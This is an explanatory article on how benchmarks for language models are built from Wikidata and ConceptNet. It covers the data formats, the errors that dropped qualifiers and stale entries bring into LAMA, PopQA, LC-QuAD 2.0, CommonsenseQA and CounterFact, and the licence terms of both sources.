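# Wikidata and ConceptNet as sources for language-model benchmarks: licences, errors and outdated entries

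## What do Wikidata and ConceptNet contain?

Wikidata and ConceptNet are free collections of facts that computer programs can search. Wikidata, which the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2012, mostly describes particular things, such as people, places, books, companies, genes and scientific articles. ConceptNet, which grew out of a project that the MIT Media Lab started in 1999, describes what words mean and how ordinary objects and events are related. Researchers use both to make tests for language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

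A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with an answer that counts as correct, called the gold answer. A model's score is usually the share of questions on which its answer matches the gold answer. Writing thousands of questions by hand takes time and money, but a small program can generate them from a collection of facts. For example, it can turn the entry (France, capital, Paris) into the question "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" as the gold answer.

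A benchmark generated from Wikidata or ConceptNet inherits the errors of its source. An entry may have been false when it was added, or it may have been true then and become false since. The program that writes the questions can also turn a correct entry into a faulty question, for instance by dropping the dates between which the entry held. A wrong gold answer looks the same in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy. Which of these errors occur depends a good deal on how each collection stores facts.

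### Knowledge bases and triples

A knowledge base is a collection of facts stored in a fixed structure that a program can query. Many writers prefer the term "knowledge graph", because one can draw the things as nodes and the facts as links between them. The smallest unit is a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, in that order, such as (France, capital, Paris). In *ConceptNet 5.5*, Speer, Chin and Havasi (2017) write "a dog has a tail" as (dog, HasA, tail).

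Three other knowledge bases often appear in work on benchmarks. Freebase was a volunteer-edited knowledge base owned by Google, which announced in December 2014 that it would close Freebase in favour of Wikidata. Researchers still use the last snapshot, a dated copy that no longer changes. DBpedia consists of facts that a program extracts from infoboxes, the summary panels beside Wikipedia articles. YAGO began at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics as a combination of Wikipedia and the lexical database WordNet, and its recent versions take most of their facts from Wikidata.

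### One Wikidata item, taken apart

Each thing that Wikidata describes has its own page, called an item, with an identifier made of the letter Q and a number, such as Q76 for Barack Obama. Identifiers distinguish items that share a name, such as the singer Elvis Presley (Q303) and the album *Elvis Presley* (Q610926). Each item also has a label (its name, given once per language), a short description and any number of aliases. Relations, which Wikidata calls properties, also have pages, with identifiers that start with P. For example, *position held* is P39. There are about 12,000 properties, according to *Seeing and Knowing in the Wild* (2025).

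The body of the page is a list of statements. A statement is Wikidata's form of a triple, with room for more. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, use a compact notation for it, in which the triple comes first and the extra details follow in square brackets. Obama's presidency looks like this:

(Barack Obama, position held, President of the United States) [start time: 20 January 2009, end time: 20 January 2017]

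The details in brackets are qualifiers. Falquet and Aljalbout start from an older distinction between contextual and additional qualifiers. A contextual qualifier limits where or when a statement holds: one of IBM's official websites is official only for Germany, and Obama was president only between those two dates. An additional qualifier, such as the name of the predecessor, adds information without changing what the statement means. Falquet and Aljalbout also found qualifiers that fit neither description, such as those that mark a value as uncertain. A program that generates questions is more likely to introduce errors by dropping contextual qualifiers than additional ones.

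A statement can also carry references, which point to the source of the claim. According to Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, references "merely state where a data value comes from", and the source may be wrong.

Every Wikidata statement has a rank: preferred, normal or deprecated. Normal is the default and implies no judgement. Editors give preferred rank to the most current value, or to the one with the best consensus behind it, so in a city's list of mayors the present mayor should have preferred rank and the earlier ones normal rank. Deprecated rank is for errors and for beliefs that were "never correct" although people once held them; the help page's example is the Earth as the centre of the cosmos. Wikidata calls such beliefs "outdated knowledge", which is confusing because values that were once true should not be deprecated. Editors should leave those at normal rank and add an end date. *WiDiff*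 (2026) describes the result as a record of the world's history alongside its current state.

When Wikidata editors notice that a statement is not true, they can mark it with deprecated rank if it was always false, or with an end date if it has stopped being true. Both marks are stored outside the triple, so a program that copies only the triple loses them.

### What the "truthy" export drops

Many programs copy only the triple because Wikidata offers a version of its data in that form. *SQuIREL* (2026) describes two forms in which the same fact can appear. In the direct form, a single link runs from the item to the value, as in "Obama, position held, President of the United States". In the full form, the item links to a node representing the statement, which links to the value, start date, end date, rank and reference, so this one fact about Obama takes at least six triples.

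The developers call the direct links "truthy" data. According to *RDF binding*, part of the manual for Wikibase, the software that runs Wikidata, the full export contains every statement whatever its rank. The truthy export omits deprecated statements and, where a property has both preferred and normal values, the normal ones too. It also leaves out ranks, qualifiers and references. The developers did this, according to the manual, to make the data much simpler and easier to query, with values similar to those an infobox would show.

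The effect on an office-holder depends on what editors have done with the ranks.

| In the full record | In the truthy export |
|---|---|
| A city's present mayor (preferred) and four past mayors (normal), all with dates | The present mayor, without dates |
| The same five mayors, but no editor has set a preferred rank | All five, without dates |
| Obama's past offices (all normal), each with start and end dates | Every office, without dates |
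| A wrong birth date (deprecated) beside the right one (normal) | The right birth date |

The design works well in the first and last rows, but questions based on the middle rows go wrong. (Barack Obama, position held, President of the United States) is true if "held" includes the past. It is false as an answer to "Who is the president of the United States?", and the export keeps no information that a program could use to detect this. Editors who follow the help page exactly will produce the third row, so it isn't an editing mistake either.

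Anyone who queries Wikidata directly faces the same choice. The query language is SPARQL, and its shortest form on Wikidata, which puts the prefix `wdt:` before the property, returns only truthy values. Getting dates and ranks requires a longer query that goes through the statement node, and some knowledge of how the data are laid out. Falquet and Aljalbout warn that results are meaningful only if the query takes contextual qualifiers into account.

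### How large Wikidata is, and what fills it

Falquet and Aljalbout counted 1,624,567,397 statements in the copy of Wikidata from 1 January 2025, and the total was about 1.65 billion a little later that year. By October 2026, Wikidata had more than 123 million pages for items, properties and words. Counts of triples are much higher and vary with the method. *Seeing and Knowing in the Wild* gives 10 billion for 2025. OpenLink Software's *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025) reports 8,075,658,375 for the truthy data alone. Truthy data has only one triple per statement, but the count also includes a triple for each label and description in each language.

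These totals are a poor guide to how much general knowledge Wikidata offers for benchmark questions. Roughly a third of the items are records of scholarly articles, according to The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, and *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026) puts the scholarly share of the triples at over half. Falquet and Aljalbout count 303 million statements that use the property *cites work*, which links one publication to another. The two properties that name authors bring the total to 485 million, or 30% of all statements in Wikidata.

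About 20% of Wikidata's statements, some 332 million, have at least one qualifier, but far fewer have a start or end date. Of the 332 million, 195 million are author and citation statements with a number for their place in a list, and another 33 million are star brightnesses with a note of the telescope filter. That leaves about 104 million, or 6% of all statements, for every other use of qualifiers, including start and end dates. Many facts, such as a river's source or a novel's author, need no date because they do not change.

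Anyone can edit Wikidata, even without an account. The Civic Tech Field Guide, repeating Wikidata's own figures for May 2025, lists 25,203 recent contributors and 2.35 billion edits since the project began, or about twenty per item. A large part of the data came from bots, programs that copy records in bulk from other databases. Properties can have constraints, such as that a territory normally has one capital, but the software saves edits that break them and only shows a warning.

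Wikidata has no numbered editions. Each edit is public as soon as it is saved, and the Wikimedia Foundation regularly publishes complete copies for download under a public-domain dedication. A benchmark therefore reflects Wikidata as it stood on a particular day, and a careful author gives the date. In 2025 the Foundation split the query service in two, moving scholarly records to their own service, because the underlying database could no longer handle Wikidata's growth. As of July 2026, a query that joins a paper to the software it describes has to use both services, so anyone repeating an older query of this kind must first rewrite it.

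### One ConceptNet edge, taken apart

ConceptNet's unit is the edge, a link between two words or phrases. The project's front page, *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, shows a complete edge, (example, UsedFor, explain something). Its identifier is a string that combines `/r/UsedFor` for the relation, `/c/en/example` for the English term "example", and `/c/en/explain`, a shortened form of "explain something". The record also has a weight, a list of sources, the original sentence that a person typed, and a licence field.

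A second edge, (able, Antonym, cane), is wrong. The copy of ConceptNet at Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, uses it to illustrate the format. The edge comes from Verbosity, an online game in which one player gives clues to a secret word and another guesses it. Its original sentence is "able is the opposite of cane", presumably a mangled Cain and Abel, and its weight is 0.299.

The weight of a ConceptNet edge is the total of the weights from all the sources that support it, not a probability. Robyn Speer, the lead developer, explained this on the project's mailing list in reply to Liu (2015), *Can anyone tell me the meaning of the weight value in ConceptNet?*. The weight per source is "ad-hoc", a number set in the code that imports that source. Another user later listed the defaults from the code: 1.0 for a volunteer's sentence, 1.0 or 2.0 for WordNet, 0.25 or 1.0 for Wiktionary,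 and from 0.1 to 15.4 for Verbosity. The user asked what threshold would remove the bad edges, but nobody replied in the thread.

In ConceptNet, an edge's weight rises with agreement among contributors. On the public browsing page, edges with one contributor have a weight of 1.0, those with two have 2.0, and (epoxy, IsA, a glue), with four contributions, has 3.46. But most of the volunteers' edges listed there have only one contributor, and among these, weight doesn't distinguish sound edges from broken ones. The edge (A tree, IsA, a living thing) has a weight of 1.0, but so do (Forests, IsA, not), where a program evidently cut a sentence in the wrong place, and (Dogs may get fleas when they, HasProperty, outside). The volunteer's sentence about fleas was true, and the error came from converting it into an edge, before any benchmark author used it.

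### Where ConceptNet's edges come from

The oldest source is Open Mind Common Sense, the 1999 project, which asked visitors to a website to type in things that everybody knows. Speer and colleagues list the others that went into version 5.5:

- Wiktionary, the volunteer dictionary
- Verbosity and similar games in other languages
- WordNet, Princeton's database of English word meanings, with its counterparts in other languages
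- JMDict, a Japanese dictionary
- OpenCyc, the free part of Cyc, a decades-long effort to write common sense down in formal logic
- a subset of DBpedia

Together these sources gave ConceptNet over 21 million edges among more than 8 million terms. Wiktionary supplied 18.1 million of the edges, about 86%, most of them translations, synonyms and word forms. The common-sense edges, such as what a car is for or what a wheel belongs to, are a small minority and come largely from Open Mind Common Sense and the games. The later file in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue has 34,074,917 edges, of which about 2.2 million, or 6%, have an original sentence attached.

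ConceptNet has a short, closed list of relations, where Wikidata has thousands. There were 36 in the 2017 paper and 34 in ConceptNet's *Relations*, the page of the project's wiki that defines them. These are some of the main ones, with the wiki's own examples:

| Relation | Meaning of (A, relation, B) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | A is a kind of B, or an instance of B | car, vehicle |
| PartOf | A is a part of B | gearshift, car |
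| UsedFor | the purpose of A is B | bridge, cross water |
| CapableOf | A can typically do B | knife, cut |
| AtLocation | B is a typical place for A | butter, refrigerator |
| Causes | A typically brings about B | exercise, sweat |
| HasPrerequisite | B has to happen before A can | dream, sleep |
| HasProperty | A can be described as B | ice, cold |
| Desires | A typically wants B | person, love |
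| Antonym | A and B are opposites in some way | hot, cold |
| RelatedTo | some positive link, of unknown kind | learn, erudition |

Because these definitions include the word "typically", a knife that cannot cut is not a counterexample to (knife, CapableOf, cut). The wiki describes AtLocation backwards, with A as the location of B, but its examples put butter in the refrigerator and Boston in Massachusetts. The table follows the examples. IsA covers both kinds and single instances, so it does not distinguish the relation in (car, IsA, vehicle) from the one in (Chicago, IsA, city).

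The terms are even less precise, because a node in ConceptNet is a word as people write it, with all its meanings. For example, "lead" is one node that covers both the metal and a dog's leash. Speer and colleagues chose this design because ambiguous words are easy to collect from ordinary text. Later versions separate some senses where the source had separated them, but much of the data is still ambiguous.

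### Releases and upkeep

According to ConceptNet's blog, whose last entry is Speer (2021), version 5.7 came out on 30 April 2019. It added 18,747 Japanese facts and better support for word senses. Version 5.8 followed on 20 May 2020 with smaller changes, separating Indonesian from Malay and filtering out slurs and obsolete meanings. Wiktionary's editors had changed the layout of English entries, which broke the program that reads them. ConceptNet therefore replaced its 2016 French and German Wiktionary data with 2020 data but kept the old data for English, the language of most benchmarks.

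KMWorld's *ConceptNet continues to improve natural language understanding in latest update* reported that the service was then handling over 500,000 queries a day, twice the figure Speer had given a year earlier. On 16 April 2021, Speer announced a last day at Luminoso, the company that hosted the project, promised that "ConceptNet will continue," and directed readers to a new site for future updates. Two months later Basaldúa (2021), in *An updated prebuilt graph of version 5.8*, pointed out on the mailing list that the downloads page still offered 5.7 as the latest ready-made file, while the website ran 5.8. Nobody replied. ConceptNet (2020) had publicly posted the raw material for 5.8 in a 47-gigabyte archive, but using it meant running the whole build. Researchers who downloaded the ready-made file after 2020 therefore probably got data from 2019.

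There is no sign of a ConceptNet release after 5.8. In April 2026 the public browsing page was still online and still labelled "ConceptNet 5.8". The MIT Media Lab's *Common sense for artificial intelligence* calls ConceptNet a current open data project, and Havasi, in *ConceptNet*, names four people now working on it, but neither mentions a new version. It is unclear whether the programming interface that let other software query ConceptNet still works.

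### Dated facts and undated generalisations

A typical Wikidata statement is about one named thing and is either true or false at a given time. For example, the question of who was president of the United States on 1 March 2012 has one answer that anyone can look up. A typical ConceptNet edge is a generalisation about a word. The edge (vegetables, HasProperty, cultivated in the yard) is true of some vegetables and some yards, and no source would settle whether it is correct. Edges have no field for the period in which they hold, but most don't need one because generalisations such as "bridges are for crossing water" are unlikely to become outdated.

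Benchmarks mostly use Wikidata for facts about particular entities and ConceptNet for general knowledge, although each contains some of both. Wikidata has an item for milk, with white as its colour, and ConceptNet has an edge that puts the Middle East in Asia. The difference affects what it means for an entry to be wrong. Showing that a Wikidata statement is wrong requires a source and a date, while showing that a ConceptNet edge is wrong requires agreement about what is typical, and people may not agree.

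A reader who finds a mistake on Wikidata can correct it in a minute. Every later copy will include the correction, but benchmarks made from earlier copies will still contain the mistake. The ConceptNet website asked readers to email mistakes to Speer, who in 2020 expected to fix reported edges quickly. ConceptNet has had no release since then, so a researcher who downloads it today still gets erroneous edges such as (Forests, IsA, not).

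## How is an entry turned into a test question?

To build a benchmark from a knowledge base, a researcher chooses relations, samples subjects, filters out unsuitable entries, puts the rest into words, adds alternative spellings or wrong options, and sets a rule for marking. A program then applies these decisions to thousands of entries. The process can turn a true entry into a question with a wrong gold answer.

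### From a Wikidata statement to a question

*AKEW* (2024), a benchmark for methods that update what a model has learned, includes questions about facts that have changed. One of them starts from two Wikidata statements:

(United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson) [start time: 24 July 2019, end time: 6 September 2022]

(United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak) [start time: 25 October 2022]

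The question is "Who is the head of government of United Kingdom?", with Sunak as the new answer and Johnson as the old one. Liz Truss, who held the office for the seven weeks in between, does not appear.

The first step in making a question from this record is to choose a relation. Answers are easiest to mark when the relation has only one per subject. "Head of government" has one answer on any given day, but dozens over the country's history. Even a careful choice of relation doesn't guarantee a question with one answer. For a test made of multi-step questions, *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) kept only Wikidata relations with a single answer. One language model wrote the questions and another checked whether each had exactly one findable answer. Only 62% passed, compared with 98% of the questions that the same two models produced from linked Wikipedia pages. These figures are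 rough because the checker was a model.

A program can then choose subjects at random, by popularity or from a list of important topics, which would include the United Kingdom. A common filter removes subjects with more than one recorded answer. The United Kingdom passes only if editors have set a preferred rank, because otherwise the truthy export has more than one prime minister, as with a city's mayors. The filter therefore keeps changeable facts only if Wikidata's editors have maintained them well.

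Verbalisation turns a triple into ordinary language, usually with a template such as "Who is the head of government of [subject]?" The template puts the question in the present tense, although the triple has lost its dates. It also replaces the subject's identifier with its name, which several things may share. Some researchers have a language model vary the wording, which can change the meaning. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) reports that GPT-4 occasionally produced templates that did not suit the relation.

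The program can then collect other names for the answer from its Wikidata page, so that "Alexander Boris de Pfeffel Johnson" is also accepted. A multiple-choice test also needs wrong options, which usually come from other things of the same kind that have no matching statement. This assumes that a missing statement is false. A program that had only the two statements above could offer Liz Truss as a wrong option in a question about 1 October 2022, when she was prime minister.

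What counts as correct depends on how much of the record the program copied, and when.

| What the program copies | Question | Gold answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current value, in 2021 | Who is the head of government? | Boris Johnson | Wrong since September 2022 |
| The current value, in 2023 | Who is the head of government? | Rishi Sunak | Wrong since July 2024 |
| Every value, without dates | Who is the head of government? | Any prime minister on record | Accepts people who left office long ago |
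| Every value, with dates | Who was the head of government on 1 March 2020? | Boris Johnson | Stays right |

The statement about Johnson was true in 2021 and is still true today if its dates are included. The gold answers in the first two rows were right at first and became outdated. The gold answer in the third row was faulty from the start, although every entry it was based on was true.

### LAMA: filling in a blank

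In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) wanted to know how many facts a language model learns from its training text. Their test, LAMA, gives the model a sentence with one word missing. By their definition, a model knows the triple (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it can complete "Dante was born in ___" with "Florence".

The Wikidata part covers 41 relations, with at most 1,000 facts for each and 34,039 in all. It is called T-REx, after an earlier dataset in which a program matched Wikidata triples to sentences in Wikipedia. Petroni and colleagues wrote one template for each relation. They found that other wordings gave better or worse results for some relations, so they treat a score as a lower bound on what a model knows.

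To mark an item, LAMA ranks about 21,000 words by the probability the model assigns to each in the blank. The model's answer counts as correct if the recorded answer ranks first. This works only for answers that are a single token, the unit of text a model processes, often a whole word. Answers like "Florence" can be used but "Boris Johnson" is too long, so LAMA is mostly about things with short names, such as countries, cities, languages and professions.

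The templates leave out dates, as some of the paper's sample items show. The gold answer to "Dani Alves plays with ___" is Barcelona, but Alves, a Brazilian footballer, left the club in 2016, three years before LAMA appeared. For "Pope Clement VII has the position of ___", BERT-large, the best of the models tested, ranked "cardinal" above "pope". Clement had been a cardinal before he became pope, and the sentence doesn't specify a date.

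Relations with many right answers cause another problem. The gold answer to "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___" is Uganda, but BERT-large ranked India first and Uganda second. Before marking, LAMA removes the other recorded answers from the ranking, so it removes "India" only if Kenya's relations with India are also in the data. BERT-large scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as *capital of*, 34.2% on relations where many subjects share an answer, and 24.3% on relations where a subject can have several answers. Unrecorded right answers may account for some of the drop to 24.3%, though these relations may also be harder to learn.

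The ConceptNet part has 11,458 facts from 16 relations and needs no templates. For each fact, Petroni and colleagues looked up a sentence that a volunteer had typed into Open Mind Common Sense and blanked out the object. This avoids clumsy machine-made wording, but only the volunteer's word counts as correct. The gold answer to "Birds have ___" is "feathers", so BERT-large's first choice, "wings", was marked wrong. Its first choice for "Typing requires ___" was "patience", which was also marked wrong because the gold answer is "speed". BERT-large scored 19.2% on this part, and Petroni and colleagues called some of the rejected answers "surprisingly reasonable".

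### PopQA: templates and popularity

Older question sets are mostly about famous subjects. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) built PopQA to test models on obscure ones. It has about 14,000 questions drawn from 16 Wikidata relations. Each relation has a handwritten template, such as "Who was the director of [subject]?", "In what country is [subject]?" or "What is [subject]'s occupation?"

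PopQA accepts every object that Wikidata records for the subject and relation, whereas LAMA tests one at a time. It also accepts other names for each object. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) points out that this makes a right answer in different words less likely to be marked wrong. An answer counts as correct if it contains any accepted name, which favours a model that lists several guesses.

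This design can still mark a correct answer wrong when Wikidata's list is incomplete. Mallen and colleagues give the question "Who was the producer of The Faculty?", about a 1998 horror film, with Robert Rodriguez as the only gold answer. One version of GPT-3 named both Elizabeth Avellan and Rodriguez and was marked correct. Another version, which had access to a Wikipedia passage, named only Avellan and was marked wrong, although she did produce the film.

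Questions can also be ambiguous because they show only the subject's name, not its separate Wikidata identifier. "In what country is Pierre?" refers to the capital of South Dakota, and GPT-3 was marked wrong for placing Pierre in France. When given a passage about an American basketball player with the surname Pierre, it replied that Pierre was from the United States and was marked correct by accident. Other ambiguous subjects in the printed examples are a film called *Black*, a magazine called *Unknown* and a singer who shares the name Michael Shelley with a mathematician.

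The way that Mallen and colleagues sampled the triples may have increased the number of such names. If they had drawn at random, obscure subjects would have swamped the rest, so they kept a triple only if

f > exp(8R − 6)

Here f is how often the subject's names occur in an 800-megabyte sample of web text, and R is a random number between 0 and 1. If f is a plain count, a subject that never occurs in the sample is never kept. One that occurs once is kept when R is below 0.75, or three times in four, and one that occurs eight times is always kept. The paper does not discuss that this excludes the most obscure subjects, although the benchmark is about obscurity. Nor does it discuss that subjects named after common words are unusually likely to be included, because an exact match for *Black* also finds other uses of the word.

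After sampling, Mallen and colleagues used the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page as a stand-in for how often the subject comes up on the web, and so in the text that models learn from. Later work supports this measure, within limits. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability a model assigns to the name, with a range of 0.51 to 0.85 across 22 models. Page views can also jump after a model's training has ended. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) gives Greenland as an example.

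PopQA's answers are less likely to become outdated than those of most Wikidata benchmarks because of the relations it uses. A film's director or a person's father does not change, though an occupation or a religion can. For some relations, a model can guess the answer. A town's name may reveal its country, and "red" is often a good guess for a colour. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) therefore left out the guessable relations when it used PopQA. It also left out "capital of" because the listed answers were too unreliable.

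### LC-QuAD 2.0: a stored query in place of an answer

LAMA and PopQA test a model's recall of facts. In knowledge-graph question answering (KGQA), a system can search the knowledge base, and the hard part is turning a question into the right search. *LC-QuAD 2.0* (Dubey, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) provides 30,000 questions for this task, each paired with a SPARQL query. The release contains no answers, so a user has to run the query to get the gold answer.

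Dubey and colleagues started with the subjects of Wikipedia's "vital articles", a list of important topics that volunteers maintain. They preferred it to a ranking by popularity, which would have included too many entries about people. They wrote 22 query templates and listed which relations suited each type of question. *Place of birth*, for instance, makes no sense in a "how many" question. A program filled in the templates and turned each query into a rough, often ungrammatical question.

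Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then worked on the question in three rounds. They first rewrote the rough question in natural English, then paraphrased the result. In the third round they compared the versions and judged whether the meaning had stayed the same, but no round included checking whether the answer was true.

Because the queries can use qualifiers, LC-QuAD 2.0 can include questions that a bare triple cannot support, such as "With whom did Barack Obama get married in 1992?" A query of this kind could also find who led the British government on a given date, but the template has to request the date explicitly. *OmniRetrieval* (2026), which uses the dataset, lists the Wikidata prefixes for qualifiers in its instructions to the model, but all the sample queries it prints use the short truthy form.

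Two types of question rely heavily on Wikidata being complete. The first asks for a count, such as "What is the number of siblings of Edward III of England?" The query counts the recorded siblings, so one missing statement gives a wrong total. *CounQER* (2020), a system that looks for numbers in knowledge bases, found that Wikidata gave Charlie Chaplin's number of children as 6 but listed 9 by name. A question about the number of his children would have had either 6 or 9 as its gold answer, depending on the query. The second type is the yes-or-no question, such as "Did Breaking Bad have 5 seasons?" Dubey and colleagues had their program generate false facts to produce questions with the answer "no". If a generated fact were true but missing from Wikidata, the gold answer would wrongly be "no".

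The advantage of a stored query is that rerunning it updates the gold answer with any corrections made to Wikidata. But the query can also stop working, and Kosten, Cudré-Mauroux and Stockinger (2023) warn in *Spider4SPARQL* that this happens often as knowledge bases change. *MARS* (2026), which describes a KGQA system, reports running the roughly 6,000 test queries on its own copy of Wikidata and keeping only the 4,624 that ran successfully and returned a result.

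Marking also works differently here. The usual method compares what the system's query returns with what the stored query returns, and different queries can return the same answer. Of the 60 questions that *MARS* got right on another KGQA benchmark, QALD-9-plus, it answered 26 with a query that differed from the stored one. If both queries read the same false entry, they return the same false answer and the system is marked correct. A false entry therefore does little harm to a test of searching, but if the same question were put to a chatbot without access to Wikidata, a true answer would be marked wrong.

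### CommonsenseQA: telling related concepts apart

Turning ConceptNet's edges directly into questions with a program gives poor results. For example, "Where is a river?" has many possible answers. *COMMONSENSEQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) instead used the edges as prompts for human writers.

CommonsenseQA first discarded ConceptNet edges whose relation was vague, such as RelatedTo, or already closely studied by other researchers, such as IsA. It also discarded edges with a term that was not English or had more than four words. That left 236,208 edges with 22 relations. A program then looked for sets of three edges that shared the same first concept and relation. One set links "river" by AtLocation to "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley".

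A Mechanical Turk worker saw the four concepts and wrote three questions about rivers, each with a different one of the other three concepts as its only right answer. For "waterfall", the worker asked where on a river an upright cup would fill with water in sunny weather. The worker then added two more wrong options to each question. Here they were "pebble", taken from ConceptNet, where it has the same relation to "river", and "mountain", which the worker invented. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes both extra options as unconnected to the question's concept in ConceptNet, which does not match the original account.

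Three of the four wrong options therefore come from edges that ConceptNet contains. Bridges and valleys are found at rivers, and they are wrong only because of the details that the writer put into the question. The gold answer thus depends on the writer's skill and hardly at all on the edge. The writers did not see the relation, and "What do audiences clap for?" came from an AtLocation edge but has nothing to do with places. A careless question therefore does more damage here than in LAMA, and a nonsensical edge does less, because a writer can still make a sensible question out of two oddly matched words.

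Two workers from a different group then tried each question, which was kept if at least one of them chose the gold answer. This check removed 15% of the questions, and 12,247 of the 16,242 originally written reached the final dataset. The rule is lenient. If two options are equally good and each worker picks one of them at random, the chance that at least one picks the gold answer is 1 − (1/2)², or 75%. Even a question with no best answer, where both workers guess among all five options, passes 36% of the time.

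CommonsenseQA draws heavily on one relation and a few writers. ConceptNet's AtLocation relation supplied 47% of the questions, and ten of the 122 writers produced more than 85% of them. Talmor and colleagues found that people answered 89% of the questions they were given correctly, while the best model of the time managed 56%.

### CounterFact and research on what models store

Some researchers use Wikidata facts to study the inside of a model. Model editing, for example, tries to change a single fact in a trained model without retraining it. Testing an editing method requires a claim that the model hasn't already learned, and the simplest choice is a false one. Meng and colleagues (2022) built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, for this purpose in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

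Each record starts from a triple in ParaRel, an earlier collection that pairs Wikidata triples with several handwritten wordings of each relation. A program replaces the object with another that occurs with the same relation. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) prints an example in which the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux changes from French to English. An edit then has to pass three tests:

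- The edited model should find "English" more probable than "French" after "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is".
- It should do the same after other wordings, such as "Danielle Darrieux, a native".
- It should still prefer "French" for other people, such as Montesquieu. A SPARQL query finds these neighbours by looking for subjects with the same recorded answer.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three success rates, 3 / (1/E + 1/P + 1/N), so a single low rate lowers it sharply. Meng and colleagues' editing method reached 100%, 96.4% and 75.4% on GPT-2 XL, for an overall score of 89.2.

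These tests assume that the original object is true, that its replacement is false, that the neighbours share the original, and that nothing else should change. The first assumption matters least, because a method can install "English" whether or not "French" was right. An error in a neighbour's record matters more, because a model will lose points for being right. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL favoured the recorded answer for only 78.1% of the neighbours. Gaps in the model's knowledge probably explain most of the failures, but the score can't distinguish them from errors in the records.

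A replacement meant to be false can turn out to be true. ParaRel lists both Sony and Nintendo as makers of the SNES-CD, a games console, according to *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), so swapping one for the other produces another true statement. The same analysis found two identical entries for the Audi R8, one for a racing prototype and one for a sports car, and 280 duplicates among the 900 entries for official languages. Many papers on editing use a later version of CounterFact without contradictory records. For example, *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) uses this version, with 20,877 records.

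The wording of a prompt can also make a record ambiguous. One CounterFact edit makes the musician Frank Jakobsen play "pastoral". In Wikidata this clearly means pastoral music, but the prompts don't include that context, and the edited models wrote about landscapes. The assumption that an edit should change nothing else can also be wrong. If an edit makes the chemist Carl Bosch a Canadian citizen, a model might reasonably move his birthplace to Canada too. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025), which gives this example, used GPT-4 to filter out such test items.

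Research on whether models represent truth internally also needs thousands of labelled true and false statements, to test whether a model's internal activity differs between them. The true statements come from triples, and the false ones are made by swapping a triple's object for another. Work on where models store facts relies on the same labels. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) defines the true object as the one that "correctly completes" the fact and takes it from CounterFact, and *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) uses CounterFact's original facts without the edits. If the label is wrong, a model that represents the truth correctly will appear not to.

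One safeguard is to keep only facts that the model already gets right. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023), a study of whether models follow a text that contradicts what they have learned, kept the ParaRel triples for which GPT-2 XL ranked the recorded object first. This removes errors that the model does not repeat, but leaves in any that reached both Wikidata and the model's training text, for instance through the same Wikipedia article.

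### Use in 2025 and 2026

All five datasets are still in use. *Co-LMLM* (2026) tests a new kind of model on PopQA and the Wikidata part of LAMA. *Search From the Start* (November 2026) includes PopQA among its eight question-answering tests. *Model What Matters* (2026) also uses PopQA, but describes it as questions about popular culture, which suggests that some people who report PopQA scores haven't looked closely at the questions.

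*SAGA* (Zhang and Tsuda, 2026), *MARS* and *OmniRetrieval* all use LC-QuAD 2.0. In *General Decision Models* (2026), one model answered 91% of a sample of 200 CommonsenseQA questions correctly, slightly more than the people Talmor and colleagues tested in 2018. *DOW-KE* (2026) describes CounterFact as one of the most influential benchmarks for model editing.

Papers that name the same dataset often use different questions from it. *Co-LMLM* takes the 1,399 PopQA questions whose subjects have fewer than 100 page views a month, and counts an answer only if it appears in the first 100 characters. *In-Cell Learning* takes 2,000 questions with fewer than 300 views and accepts only whole-word matches. *MARS* uses 4,624 questions from LC-QuAD 2.0, while Zhang and Tsuda use 826. A faulty question may therefore affect one paper's score but not another's.

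## What do the licences require of a benchmark, and do benchmarks comply?

Wikidata's licence allows anyone to copy its data into a benchmark and release the result on any terms, without crediting Wikidata. ConceptNet's licence requires credit and, in some circumstances, that the benchmark carry the same licence. These conditions apply only to copying that the law would otherwise forbid. Much of what goes into a benchmark is fact, which anyone can copy without permission, so the legal duties are often lighter than those stated in the licence. However, many datasets carry labels that omit or contradict their sources' licences.

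### CC0 and CC BY-SA 4.0

Both licences come from Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes standard terms for sharing copyrighted work. Wikidata uses CC0 1.0, a waiver by which rights holders permanently give up their copyright and related rights in a work, including the European database right. Some countries do not let authors give up every right, so CC0 also includes an unconditional licence to use whatever the waiver fails to cover. Creative Commons says this places a database "as close as possible into the worldwide public domain". Benchmark builders who use Wikidata therefore don't have to credit it and can release their benchmarks under any licence.

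CC0 gives no warranty, and people can waive only their own rights. If a Wikidata editor copied protected material, its owner still holds all their rights to it.

ConceptNet as a whole is under CC BY-SA 4.0, the Attribution-ShareAlike licence. It lets people copy, change and sell the data, on conditions that take effect when they share it with the public. The attribution condition ("BY") requires them to name the creators, keep any copyright notices, link to the licence and mention any changes. Under the share-alike condition ("SA"), anyone who shares an adapted version must put it under the same licence, a later version of it, or another licence that Creative Commons lists as compatible, and may not add restrictions. The list is very short and includes neither the MIT licence, which is common for software, nor any non-commercial licence. A user who breaks the conditions loses the licence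 automatically, but regains it by fixing the problem within 30 days of discovering it.

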